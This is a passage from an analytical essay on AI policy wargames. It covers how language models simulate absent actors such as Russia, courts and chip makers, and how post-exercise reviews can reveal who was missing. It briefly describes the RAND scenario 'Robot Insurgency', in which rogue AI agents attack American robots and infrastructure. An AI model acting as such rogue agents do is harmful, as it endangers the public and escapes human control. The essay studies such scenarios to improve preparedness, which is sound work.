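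The attachés and four outside Russia specialists then judged how realistic the model had been. People in both groups recognised its tendency to choose deniable pressure short of war as typical of Russia. Both groups also thought it gave too little weight to Russia's leadership. For example, it never used direct contact between heads of state to pressure an opponent.

The specialists and the participants had different complaints about escalation. The specialists found the model too rational because it made no nuclear threats and never reacted out of all proportion. One remarked that the real Kremlin is not always logical and measured. To participants, the pressure seemed to continue whatever NATO did, as if it had been decided beforehand. But Wolfe also reports that the model adapted to NATO's moves. Both may be true if the model changed its methods but kept increasing the pressure at a steady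 rate. Wolfe does not say how many judges held each view.

A simulated opponent can also seem more convincing to players who have minutes to respond than to specialists who review the game afterwards. Organisers who ask only the players whether a simulated actor was realistic may therefore overestimate its realism.

The model made factual errors too. It offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland. It based a "Scientific Safety Zone" on a 1974 treaty on safety at sea, until the Latvian attaché pointed out that the treaty does not provide for such zones. The second error came to light only because someone in the room knew the treaty. If a model plays a judge for a group without a lawyer, an invented legal power could go into the after-action report unchallenged.

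Some of the gaps came from the prompt. The organisers included Russia's domestic security and foreign intelligence services but left out the GRU, its military intelligence agency. Wolfe thinks this may be why the model made too little use of aggressive covert operations. China appeared only as part of the escalation penalty, so it could not offer Russia help or refuse it. Organisers who use a model to play an absent country therefore still have to decide which actors within that country to include.

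Current models would probably make fewer factual errors than ChatGPT 4.0. But it would still be hard to know whether they portrayed Russia accurately, because the test relied on the opinions of Western officers and specialists, not on how Russian leaders behaved in the same crisis.

### Snow Globe and its personas

In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, developed a more general tool called Snow Globe, described in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024). A language model can play any role, and another can act as the facilitator, ruling on the outcome of each turn. Each simulated player receives a record of the game so far and a persona, which is a short description of its perspective, and generates a response. People can also fill any of these roles.

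In one test, a single simulated player replaced the whole group in an exercise about an accident involving AI. It finished in less than a minute, while a small group of people may need 20 minutes or more. In a different exercise, a player with a lawyer persona was more likely to mention legal compliance than one with a data scientist persona. Even that reminder could help a committee that has forgotten to include the courts.

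Hogan and Brennen also simulated two invented countries that both wanted the same province. They gave each leader either a "dove" persona, told to avoid war at all costs, or a "hawk" persona, told to put other national interests first even if they required a war. Two doves went to war in 1 of 20 runs, a dove and a hawk in 4 runs, and two hawks in 14. This shows that the persona affects the result, but the hawks' instructions had already allowed them to start a war. Similarly, a designer who tells a simulated judge to defer to the president on national security will probably get a judge who defers.

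*Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-person game in which the CIA and In-Q-Tel used Snow Globe in April 2025. Each player had an AI assistant with a persona such as "Pacifist" or "Strategist". Three-quarters of the players who answered a survey said the assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered. All of them said it seemed accurate, but only one player had explicitly asked an assistant to share its sources and show its reasoning.

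Brennan and colleagues have also simulated historical foreign leaders, using personas written from public sources such as Wikipedia. In testing, the small model Mistral 7B often favoured negotiation even when this did not fit the persona, while a larger model did so less. The researchers say they do not aim to replicate the expertise of human specialists. They regard a model's tendency to make things up as an advantage, because it has to fill in details about fictional countries. That makes sense for a fictional country, which has no real constitution to get wrong, but the same tendency produces errors like the one about the treaty when the model plays a US federal court.

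### How closely models match human players

*Human vs. Machine* (2024) is one of two studies that gave people and language models the same game. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 national security experts to play through a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, and their discussions had what the paper calls "a farcical harmony".

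Those models are now several generations old. Personas had a clear effect in Snow Globe the same year, perhaps because they gave players goals, whereas the personas used by Lamparth and colleagues described what the players were like.

The newer comparison includes many of the actors that AI exercises leave out. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) tested six models on four simulations that students at US universities had played. The roles included Qatar, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada, Amazon and a state power utility. For each decision, players chose from a menu of three to six options.

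In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students in 25 to 54 per cent of cases, depending on the model. In the second round, they did so in only 16 to 33 per cent. Picking at random from three to six options would match the students 17 to 33 per cent of the time, so the models did little or no better than chance in that round. The fall may be partly due to the mix of scenarios. Models and students agreed most in a scenario about a wildfire, which had only one round, so the second round contained only the harder cases. The students were also outsiders, so when a model and a student disagree about what Qatar would do, the model may be right.

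The models' reasons for their choices may be a bigger problem. Solopova and colleagues found that the explanations from all six models focused on stability, coordination and reducing risk, with little reasoning about how to beat an opponent. Organisers often need a missing actor because it might refuse to cooperate. If a simulated chip maker put coordination ahead of its own sales, the Long Pause halt could look easier than it would be.

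Organisers can't correct for this by making every model more aggressive, because models differ. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes an earlier study of almost 32,000 decisions in a repeated game in which players can cooperate or betray each other. Google's model exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when they did badly as a result. If one company's model plays the court and another's plays the chip maker, a conflict between them might be due more to differences between the models than to the roles.

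The country that a model represents also matters. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites a test, based on UN Security Council records, in which models generally favoured Western countries. It also cites evidence that rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again, changes a model's decisions. A simulated Malaysia might therefore be too willing to side with the United States, or make a different decision because the facilitator reworded a question.

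### A simulated court, chip maker or small state

Even with these faults, a model could be better than leaving the actor out. A person playing a judge or TSMC might have nothing to do for most of the afternoon, but organisers can run a model only when they need it. In Long Pause, the organisers could have shown the president's order to three simulated actors and received their replies before the next turn.

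| Simulated actor | What it could add cheaply | Error that might go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Federal court | Legal objections to the halt, and a draft order that suspends part of it | An invented precedent or legal power |
| Chip maker | A demand for compensation, or an offer to limit its chips remotely | Ignorance of private contracts and stocks; obeying too readily |
| Norway or Malaysia | Conditions for switching off a data centre | Siding with Washington; a quick, united answer from a divided government |

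The errors matter least when the organisers are looking for options, which they can check with a real engineer or lawyer afterwards. They matter much more when the department wants to evaluate its plan, because a model's simulated compliance with the halt is no better evidence of what real chip makers would do than the facilitator's ruling that they obeyed.

Letting the same model play all the missing actors is also risky. The court and the chip maker might then share a mistaken belief about the law, and if the model also rules on outcomes, nobody will contradict them. Using different models would help only partly. In the simulations by Solopova and colleagues, agreement was slightly higher among the six models alone than when the students' choices were included.

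Organisers could give the simulated judge several personas, from deferential to sceptical of presidential power. If only the deferential judge lets the halt stand, the plan depends on which court hears the case. The share of runs in which the halt stands depends on which personas the organisers chose, so it is not a probability. Hogan and Brennen likewise warn against relying too much on the raw frequencies in their own results.

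A simulated court is easier to test than a simulated Russia, because courts publish their decisions and reasons. Organisers could give the model the papers from a recent dispute and compare its ruling with the real one. The case would have to be newer than the model's training data, which almost certainly includes the outcome of Truman's steel seizure, for example. For the same reason, Green excluded participants who recognised a conflict. A chip maker's private decisions aren't published, but an executive who can't spare an afternoon might still read a short transcript and mark what the real company would never do.

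## How can a post-exercise review show who was missing?

An executive can correct a transcript only if the organisers kept one and marked which lines were guesses. Most AI exercises produce some written record, and official guidance for other kinds of exercise calls for much more. But the usual forms focus on what the participants did, and hardly any include a question about who else should have been there.

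### What reviewers write down now

In RAND's exercises, a notetaker listens for the issues the players' judgements depended on, the capabilities they wished they had, and the plans, or "playbooks", they wanted to have ready. Analysts then compare the notes from several runs. For Robot Insurgency, in which rogue AI agents attack American robots and infrastructure, Smith and colleagues list seven key issues, seven capabilities and five playbooks. They have no heading for absent actors, so a reader has to work out from the other lists which outsiders the committee relied on.

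RAND did not ask about absent actors when recruiting participants either. The team started with agencies that deal with AI policy or whose national security work AGI might affect, then added people recommended by invitees and RAND's own AI policy experts. This is a sensible way to fill a committee of officials, but people tend to recommend others from their own field. Few AI policy experts would think to recommend someone who runs a robot warehouse, for example.

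Facilitators of Intelligence Rising had a form to fill in after each game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that it covered the logistics, the participants and any changes to the format, and included a narrative of the early, middle, late and final stages. Facilitators also ranked how prominent eleven themes had been, including agreements, military threats, espionage and competition for talent. A facilitator who had spoken for a court or a chip maker could mention this in the narrative, but the form, as described, had no separate place to record it.

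Facilitators completed the form for only 17 of the 43 games (40 per cent) and wrote a report for the client after about a quarter of them. For many of the others, the later study had to rely on memory, and few people remember an improvised ruling about a minor actor three years later.

The US government's guide to emergency exercises, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (HSEEP, 2020), is more thorough. Evaluators compare what happened with what should have happened under the plans. They reconstruct who decided what, when, where and how, then look for the root cause of any failure. One suggested question is which decisions would be needed "and who would make them", which is close to asking who was missing.

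HSEEP also has a formal way of representing absent organisations. In exercises where responders carry out their tasks instead of discussing them, staff in a "simulation cell" deliver messages on behalf of people and organisations that are not taking part. Planners list the scripted messages in advance, with the supposed sender of each. An evaluator could therefore use the list to identify the absent actors in the script quite easily, but not to see what staff improvised on the day.

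Little of this reaches the final report. The official template, HSEEP's *After-Action Report/Improvement Plan* (2020), lists the organisations that took part and rates how well they performed each capability. It also assigns each corrective action to an organisation and sets a completion date. Users may add sections, but the template has none for absent actors or for what the simulation cell said on their behalf.

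Because of that omission, the improvement plan can assign tasks to organisations that never agreed to them. After Long Pause, the department might write "stop chip deliveries within seven days" and name the chip makers as the responsible organisation. HSEEP provides for a meeting at which participants agree on such tasks, but the chip makers did not participate, so they might first learn of their task when they received the plan.

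HSEEP's *Participant Feedback Form* asks players to rate, from 1 to 5, whether the exercise included "the right people in terms of level and mix of disciplines". Organisers would know from an average of 2 that something was wrong, but not whom to invite next time.

Humboldt Bay Municipal Water District's *Participant Feedback Form*, from a water supplier in northern California, addresses this by following the same rating with a question about which other participants "could/should have been included". Organisers of an AI exercise could easily copy that question. The answers would still come from the people who were invited, though, and a room full of security officials may not think of anyone outside security.

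### A review in six steps

No source described so far sets out a full review of who was missing, so the procedure below is a proposal. It has a precedent in Game Element Analysis, a technique introduced by *Wargame Pathologies*, a study of how wargames go wrong. The analyst takes the elements of a game, which can include its cast, one at a time and looks for ways each could fail.

1. List the decisions and recommendations on which the findings rest, with the reasons the players gave.
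2. For each one, name the actors who could have blocked, enabled or delayed it.
3. Mark each actor's level of presence: seat, voiced by the facilitator, inject, rule or absent.
4. Log every ruling in which the facilitator spoke for an actor without a seat.
5. Trace each capability the players wished for to whoever owns it.
6. Ask outsiders to review the record.

HSEEP's reconstruction of events would supply most of the list of decisions, but it deliberately leaves out why people acted. A review looking for missing actors needs those reasons, because they often contain an assumption about somebody absent. If the president's team in Long Pause chose the embargo because "the chip makers will have to go along with it", the reviewer can see that the chip makers were missing and that a player representing them would have tested that assumption.

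Someone has to keep the log of rulings during play, because nobody will be able to reconstruct it later. Each entry needs only the actor, the question, the answer and the basis for the answer, such as a known fact, an expert's opinion, a dice roll or a guess. The entry for Long Pause would read: "Chip makers. Do they obey the halt? Yes, within a week. Guess." If the department had seen that the answer was a guess, it might have been less quick to recommend relying on the chip supply.

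Keeping the log is manageable even in a busy game. In Intelligence Rising, four teams each take two policy actions a turn, which makes 40 actions over five turns. The log only has to include the rulings that involve an absent actor. Some of those will concern secret actions, which the facilitator resolves privately with one team. The other players cannot object to a ruling they never hear, so the log may be the only way for anyone to check it.

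Reviewers can also use logs to compare facilitators. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that facilitators differed in how they handled nationalisation and in how they decided whether an advanced AI system was safe. If one facilitator always had the courts block a nationalisation and another never did, a reviewer with both logs would notice, and would discount any finding about how hard nationalisation is.

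The outside review has some support in wargaming practice. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (2017) recommends that an empowered, independent board examine the assumptions, design, play, rulings and analysis. It also advises that sponsors not play their own side or rule on outcomes, though they may play the opponent. By that reasoning, a department that wants its halt to work should not decide whether the chip makers obey it.

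AI exercises have had some review of this kind, mostly by people close to the project. RAND colleagues reviewed the Robot Insurgency report. For Intelligence Rising, Alexander Saeri, an author who had not facilitated the games, led the session in which the three facilitators pooled their recollections. Each facilitator had first written a separate list, which reduces the risk that one person's memory shapes the others'. Neither process brings in someone who knows how an absent actor would have behaved.

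The most useful outsiders are therefore people from the organisations identified in steps two and five. They should see the list of decisions and the log of rulings before the findings, so that the organisers' conclusions do not influence them. It would be enough to ask them which of these decisions their organisation could have stopped or helped, by what means, and how fast. A company may exaggerate its importance or its difficulties, so the organisers should also ask for something they can check, such as a contract term, a legal power or a technical manual.

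### Robot Insurgency, decision by decision

Smith and colleagues do not publish a list of votes, but their report contains enough information to try most of the procedure. The table covers eight courses of action that players pursued or considered, though not every group considered all eight. The committee is assumed to have had its usual members, including the secretaries of state and war.

| Course of action | Who outside the committee's agencies must act | Did everyone necessary have a seat? |
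|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the defences of military command networks | Nobody | Yes |
| Deter other states from exploiting the crisis | Nobody | Yes |
| Tell the public what to do | Nobody | Yes |
| Attack the rogue agents | Nobody if the military acts alone, otherwise data-centre owners | Depends on the method |
| Shut down selected vehicles, drones and robots | The companies that make, sell and operate them, some of them foreign | No |
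| Take vulnerable infrastructure offline | Utilities and other operators | No |
| Isolate compromised data centres | Their owners | No |
| Lock down networks together with China | The Chinese government | No |

All four groups wanted the targeted shutdown. The players recognised that it would need the companies that build, sell and deploy the machines, and that many of the machines might be imported. They had noticed that these companies were missing from the exercise, but could not find out what the companies would do.

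Naming the companies separately reveals problems that the phrase "work with companies" hides. A manufacturer may be able to stop its robots with a software command, unless the rogue agents have taken over the channel that carries it. The warehouse or hospital that operates a robot can cut its power and knows how that will affect people. A foreign manufacturer might need permission from its own government.

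The foreign manufacturers could also have forced the committee to choose between two of its aims. If some of the affected robots were Chinese, the committee would have needed help with its shutdown from firms under the government it suspected of the attack. No participant had the job of pointing this out.

A reviewer can identify some missing actors only by asking whom a decision would harm. Players regarded isolating suspect data centres as a "no-regret" option, meaning one worth taking whoever was behind the attack. But isolation could harm a data centre's customers. A hospital that keeps its patient records there would have problems within the hour, and its managers might persuade the data centre's owner to delay.

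The companies' level of presence is harder to establish. If a player asked the expert who briefed the committee whether robot makers can stop their machines remotely, the committee would probably have treated the answer as fact, and the expert would have been ruling on behalf of an absent actor. The published report does not list such answers, so a reviewer working from it can record that the companies had no seat but can't tell whether anyone spoke for them.

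Tracing the seven wanted capabilities to their owners takes only a few minutes:

- The targeted shutdown belongs largely to the companies just described.
- Rapid analysis of an AI model needs AI laboratories, where much of the talent works, and network owners, who hold the data on what the agents are doing.
- Backup systems for finance, food and health care belong mostly to banks, food companies and hospitals.
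- A back channel to China needs someone in Beijing to answer it.
- Options for deterring other states are the government's own.
- Means of counterattacking the agents are partly the government's own, though isolating a data centre may need its owner.
- Secure communications are something the government could build for itself, but they are of little use for coordinating with companies and allies who don't have them.

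At least four of the seven therefore depend on someone outside the committee. Wish lists are a good place to look for missing actors, because players often wish for things that someone else has.

### A coverage score, and how it can mislead

A reviewer can summarise the table in one number, the share of decisions for which every necessary actor had a seat. In Robot Insurgency, three of the eight courses of action qualify, or 38 per cent. If the military can attack the rogue agents without anyone's help, the share rises to 50 per cent.

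The score depends heavily on what "necessary" means. The committee can threaten other states by itself, but the threat deters nobody if China ignores it. It can also tell people not to smash their robots, but they may do it anyway. If the reviewer counts as necessary everyone who could defeat a plan, as well as everyone who must carry it out, only the defence of military networks still qualifies, and the score drops to one in eight, or 13 per cent.

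The score also depends on how the reviewer divides up the decisions. If shutting down vehicles, drones and robots counts as three decisions instead of one, the score falls from three in eight to three in ten, even though the exercise is the same.

Organisers can also raise the score just by assigning roles. If they gave a defence analyst the role of "robot industry", the answer for the shutdown would become a yes, even if the analyst had no experience of that industry. A timid committee that decided only to strengthen its own networks and wait would score 100 per cent.

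For these reasons the score is useless for ranking different exercises. It may help organisers compare versions of the same exercise if they fix the list of decisions beforehand and publish the table with the score. Even then, the rows marked "no" are more informative than the score, because organisers can use them to identify whom to contact.

Some findings can still be sound when an exercise scores low. The committee wanted to know who was behind the attack regardless of who else was in the room, and the finding that officials want a targeted shutdown is also sound. But the exercise can't support the conclusion that companies would carry one out in time.

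### When to stop adding actors

Critics can object that reviewers could always name another missing actor. If an exercise involves robots, for example, reviewers could list the factory that makes their batteries, the mine that supplies its lithium, and the government that licenses the mine. Without a limit, reviewers would find fault with every exercise, and organisers would soon ignore them.

A stopping rule can answer most of this objection. The one proposed here builds on the criterion for when an omission matters. An actor goes on the list only if the reviewer can do all of the following:

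- point to a decision in the record that the actor could have blocked, enabled or delayed
- name the means, such as a law, a contract or physical control of a machine
- show that the actor could have used those means within the period the finding covers
- say which finding or recommendation might change as a result

The review counts actors who would make the same move for the same reason as a single actor. It ends when two outsiders in a row, from different backgrounds, have read the exercise record and neither has added a missing actor who passes the review's test.

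In Robot Insurgency, a hospital that operates robots counts as a missing actor because it controls whether they are switched off and could undermine a recommendation for a quick shutdown. A dozen American robot makers with similar remote controls count as one actor, but a Chinese maker needs its own entry because it answers to a different government. The battery factory doesn't count, since cutting off new batteries would not stop a robot within a week.

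The period depends on the finding as well as the scenario. Congress would probably fail the test for an emergency shutdown in the first week. But the players' idea of building shutdown switches into connected products would take years and perhaps a new law. Congress would easily pass the test for that proposal, and so would the battery maker if the switch has to cut the power.

The rule cannot guarantee a complete list, because two reviewers may overlook the same actor. For example, a robot engineer and a utility engineer might both forget the hospital. Organisers can reduce this risk by choosing one reviewer who owns what the players wanted and another who would be harmed by the players' decisions.

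### Rerunning the exercise with one more seat

A review can show that a missing actor might have mattered. To test whether it would have, organisers can rerun the exercise with that actor included and see whether the decisions change.

RAND already plans to repeat Robot Insurgency, but with different changes. Smith and colleagues suggest that future players might be able to identify the attacker quickly, start with infrastructure the government has already invested in protecting, or receive finished playbooks to criticise. These reruns can show which capabilities would help a committee most. They could also make the missing actors harder to notice, because a committee that receives a working shutdown capability no longer has to ask the companies for anything.

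A fair test of whether a missing actor mattered would compare two versions of the exercise that differ only in one player's role. If the organisers add a robot maker to a committee of ten, they also add an eleventh person, who takes up time and may ask good questions whatever their role. The other version therefore needs an eleventh player too, such as another official. The organisers should assign groups to versions at random, keep the script and facilitator the same, and choose in advance which decision to compare. Someone who doesn't know which version a group played should judge its decision.

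The number of runs needed depends on how large a difference the seat makes. Suppose the question is whether the committee recommends a nationwide shutdown, and the organisers run each version four times. If four of the eight committees recommend it and the seat makes no difference, there is a 1 in 35 chance that all four played the same version, so a perfect split would be fairly convincing. With three runs of each version, the chance of a perfect split is 1 in 10, which is too high. Four runs of each version is the minimum, and it is enough only if the seat changes nearly every committee's recommendation.

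Real effects are likely to be smaller. If 80 per cent of committees recommend the shutdown without a robot maker and 40 per cent do with one, the organisers need about 25 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. That means 50 sessions, 100 hours of play and, with 11 people per session, 550 players. If including a robot maker lowers the share only from 80 to 60 per cent, they need more than 80 runs of each version.

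Organisers have to count groups rather than players, because people in the same room influence one another. RAND therefore got only four results from the 50 participants in Robot Insurgency. Organisers need fewer runs if they measure something more detailed than a yes or no, such as how many kinds of machine the committee would shut down.

RAND, with its hundreds of simulations, could probably run such a test for one scenario. Most organisers could not, but they can still run an exercise once or twice with a new seat to discover moves nobody had thought of, as long as they don't treat the outcome as proof of how much the seat matters.

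### The AI 2027 exercise with new seats

The animal advocates' wargame in Warsaw shows that changing which actors are included is practical even for a small organisation. Sentient Futures, which works for the welfare of all sentient beings, adapted the AI Futures Project's AI 2027 exercise. Its staff first ran the original once, unchanged, to learn how it worked. They then wrote an animal welfare scenario, ran it at a conference, and modified it again for Warsaw, where the game had four rounds in three hours.

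The new roles still included governments and leading AI laboratories, but added meat, dairy and alternative protein companies, animal advocates, funders and the media. Organisers assigned roles based on participants' knowledge. The scenario opened in January 2029, when China introduced an AI-run system for raising caged chickens in China and parts of Africa.

The added roles led to events that would be unlikely in a game about two governments and an AI company. When the European Union refused chicken from the Chinese system on regulatory grounds, China offered a cage-free version. After the United States rejected the Chinese system, American meat companies built their own. Advocates organised a strike by vegan employees of an AI company. The strike worked until the company had AGI and no longer needed those employees.

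Yet in every run, the United States and China still moved towards war and players lost sight of animal welfare. This may mean that the new actors do not affect the overall outcome, which would be useful to know when deciding whether to include them. But the runs shared the same underlying game, so the rules or the great-power roles might have produced this ending whoever else took part.

There are also too few runs to tell whether changing the seats affected the ending. The organisers changed the scenario, the players and some of the rules at the same time, so if the ending had been different, they could not have said which change caused it.

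Next time, Sentient Futures would require more of the players' actions to concern animals instead of the AI race. This would give players better practice in animal advocacy, but it would also remove the game's most interesting evidence, because players who have to act on animal welfare can't show whether governments under pressure would neglect it. Organisers who redesign an exercise this way have to choose between better practice and that evidence.

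The team has published its materials, so another group could repeat the Warsaw game with and without a single role, such as the funders. Because each run takes only three hours, an organiser could play each version four times over a few weekends.

### Reversing a ruling

An easier test is to keep the same participants and change what the facilitator told them. In Long Pause, the facilitator ruled that the chip makers obeyed. Before the debrief, the facilitator could ask the president's team whether it would still order the embargo if the AI companies already had enough chips for six months. If it would not, its recommendation depends on the facilitator's guess about the chip makers; otherwise, the ruling did not matter to the team's decision.

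In RAND's format, this test fits naturally in the closing discussion. Twenty minutes would be enough to tell the Robot Insurgency committee that the largest robot maker can't stop its machines remotely, and to ask what the committee would do instead. The test can only use rulings that someone wrote down, which is another reason to keep the log.

It also needs fewer groups, since each group serves as its own comparison. If groups that change their minds were equally likely to move in either direction, six of them would all move the same way only 1 time in 32. Six groups moving the same way would therefore be reasonable evidence, whereas a new seat might require 50 sessions.

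However, players who have just heard a ruling change may guess that the facilitator expects them to change their answer, so half the groups could hear the unfavourable ruling first and the favourable one second. The test can show only that a decision depends on the ruling, so the organisers still need to ask a chip maker which ruling is right.

Past games might already allow some rulings to be compared. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising handled nationalisation in different ways, so the 43 games amount to an unplanned experiment on how much those rulings matter. Somebody could have analysed it if every game had a completed form with a line on each nationalisation attempt, but that would be difficult with only 17 forms.

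### Comparing the exercise with later events

Later events sometimes show who was missing from an exercise. Gruetzemacher and colleagues compared their 2020 game design with what had happened by 2024. They had made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, partly to shake the players' confidence, and that pace turned out to be more accurate than their own forecasts. Their choice of actors was less accurate, since the game had no place for start-ups except as shocks.

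That comparison is useful because it separates the choice of actors from the rest of the design. A reviewer who asked only whether the game was realistic might have said yes because the technology was realistic, without questioning which actors were included.

Robot Insurgency is harder to check in this way because the attack it imagined, set in late 2025 and early 2026, did not take place. The reviewer can still look for real events that involved one of the committee's decisions, such as a government telling a company to switch something off. Two such events involved Anthropic in 2026. It won a partial injunction after the government told agencies to drop its models, but it obeyed the June order to withdraw two of them. An exercise that assumed companies always obey, or always resist, would have been wrong about one of these cases.

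A single event can show that an actor is able to intervene, but not how often it does. Reviewers also tend to remember the cases in which the actor they think was missing made a difference. A reviewer who thinks courts were missing, for example, is likely to remember an injunction against one order and forget the orders that nobody challenged.

When they publish the after-action report, organisers can guard against this by stating which events they will count. For a committee that relies on emergency orders, they might choose the next five orders that a government issues to an AI company or its suppliers. They would record for each order whether the recipient complied, whether a court, a legislature or another government changed the result, and how long that took. If nobody outside the government affects any of the five within a week, a committee without those actors is probably good enough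 for a week-long scenario.
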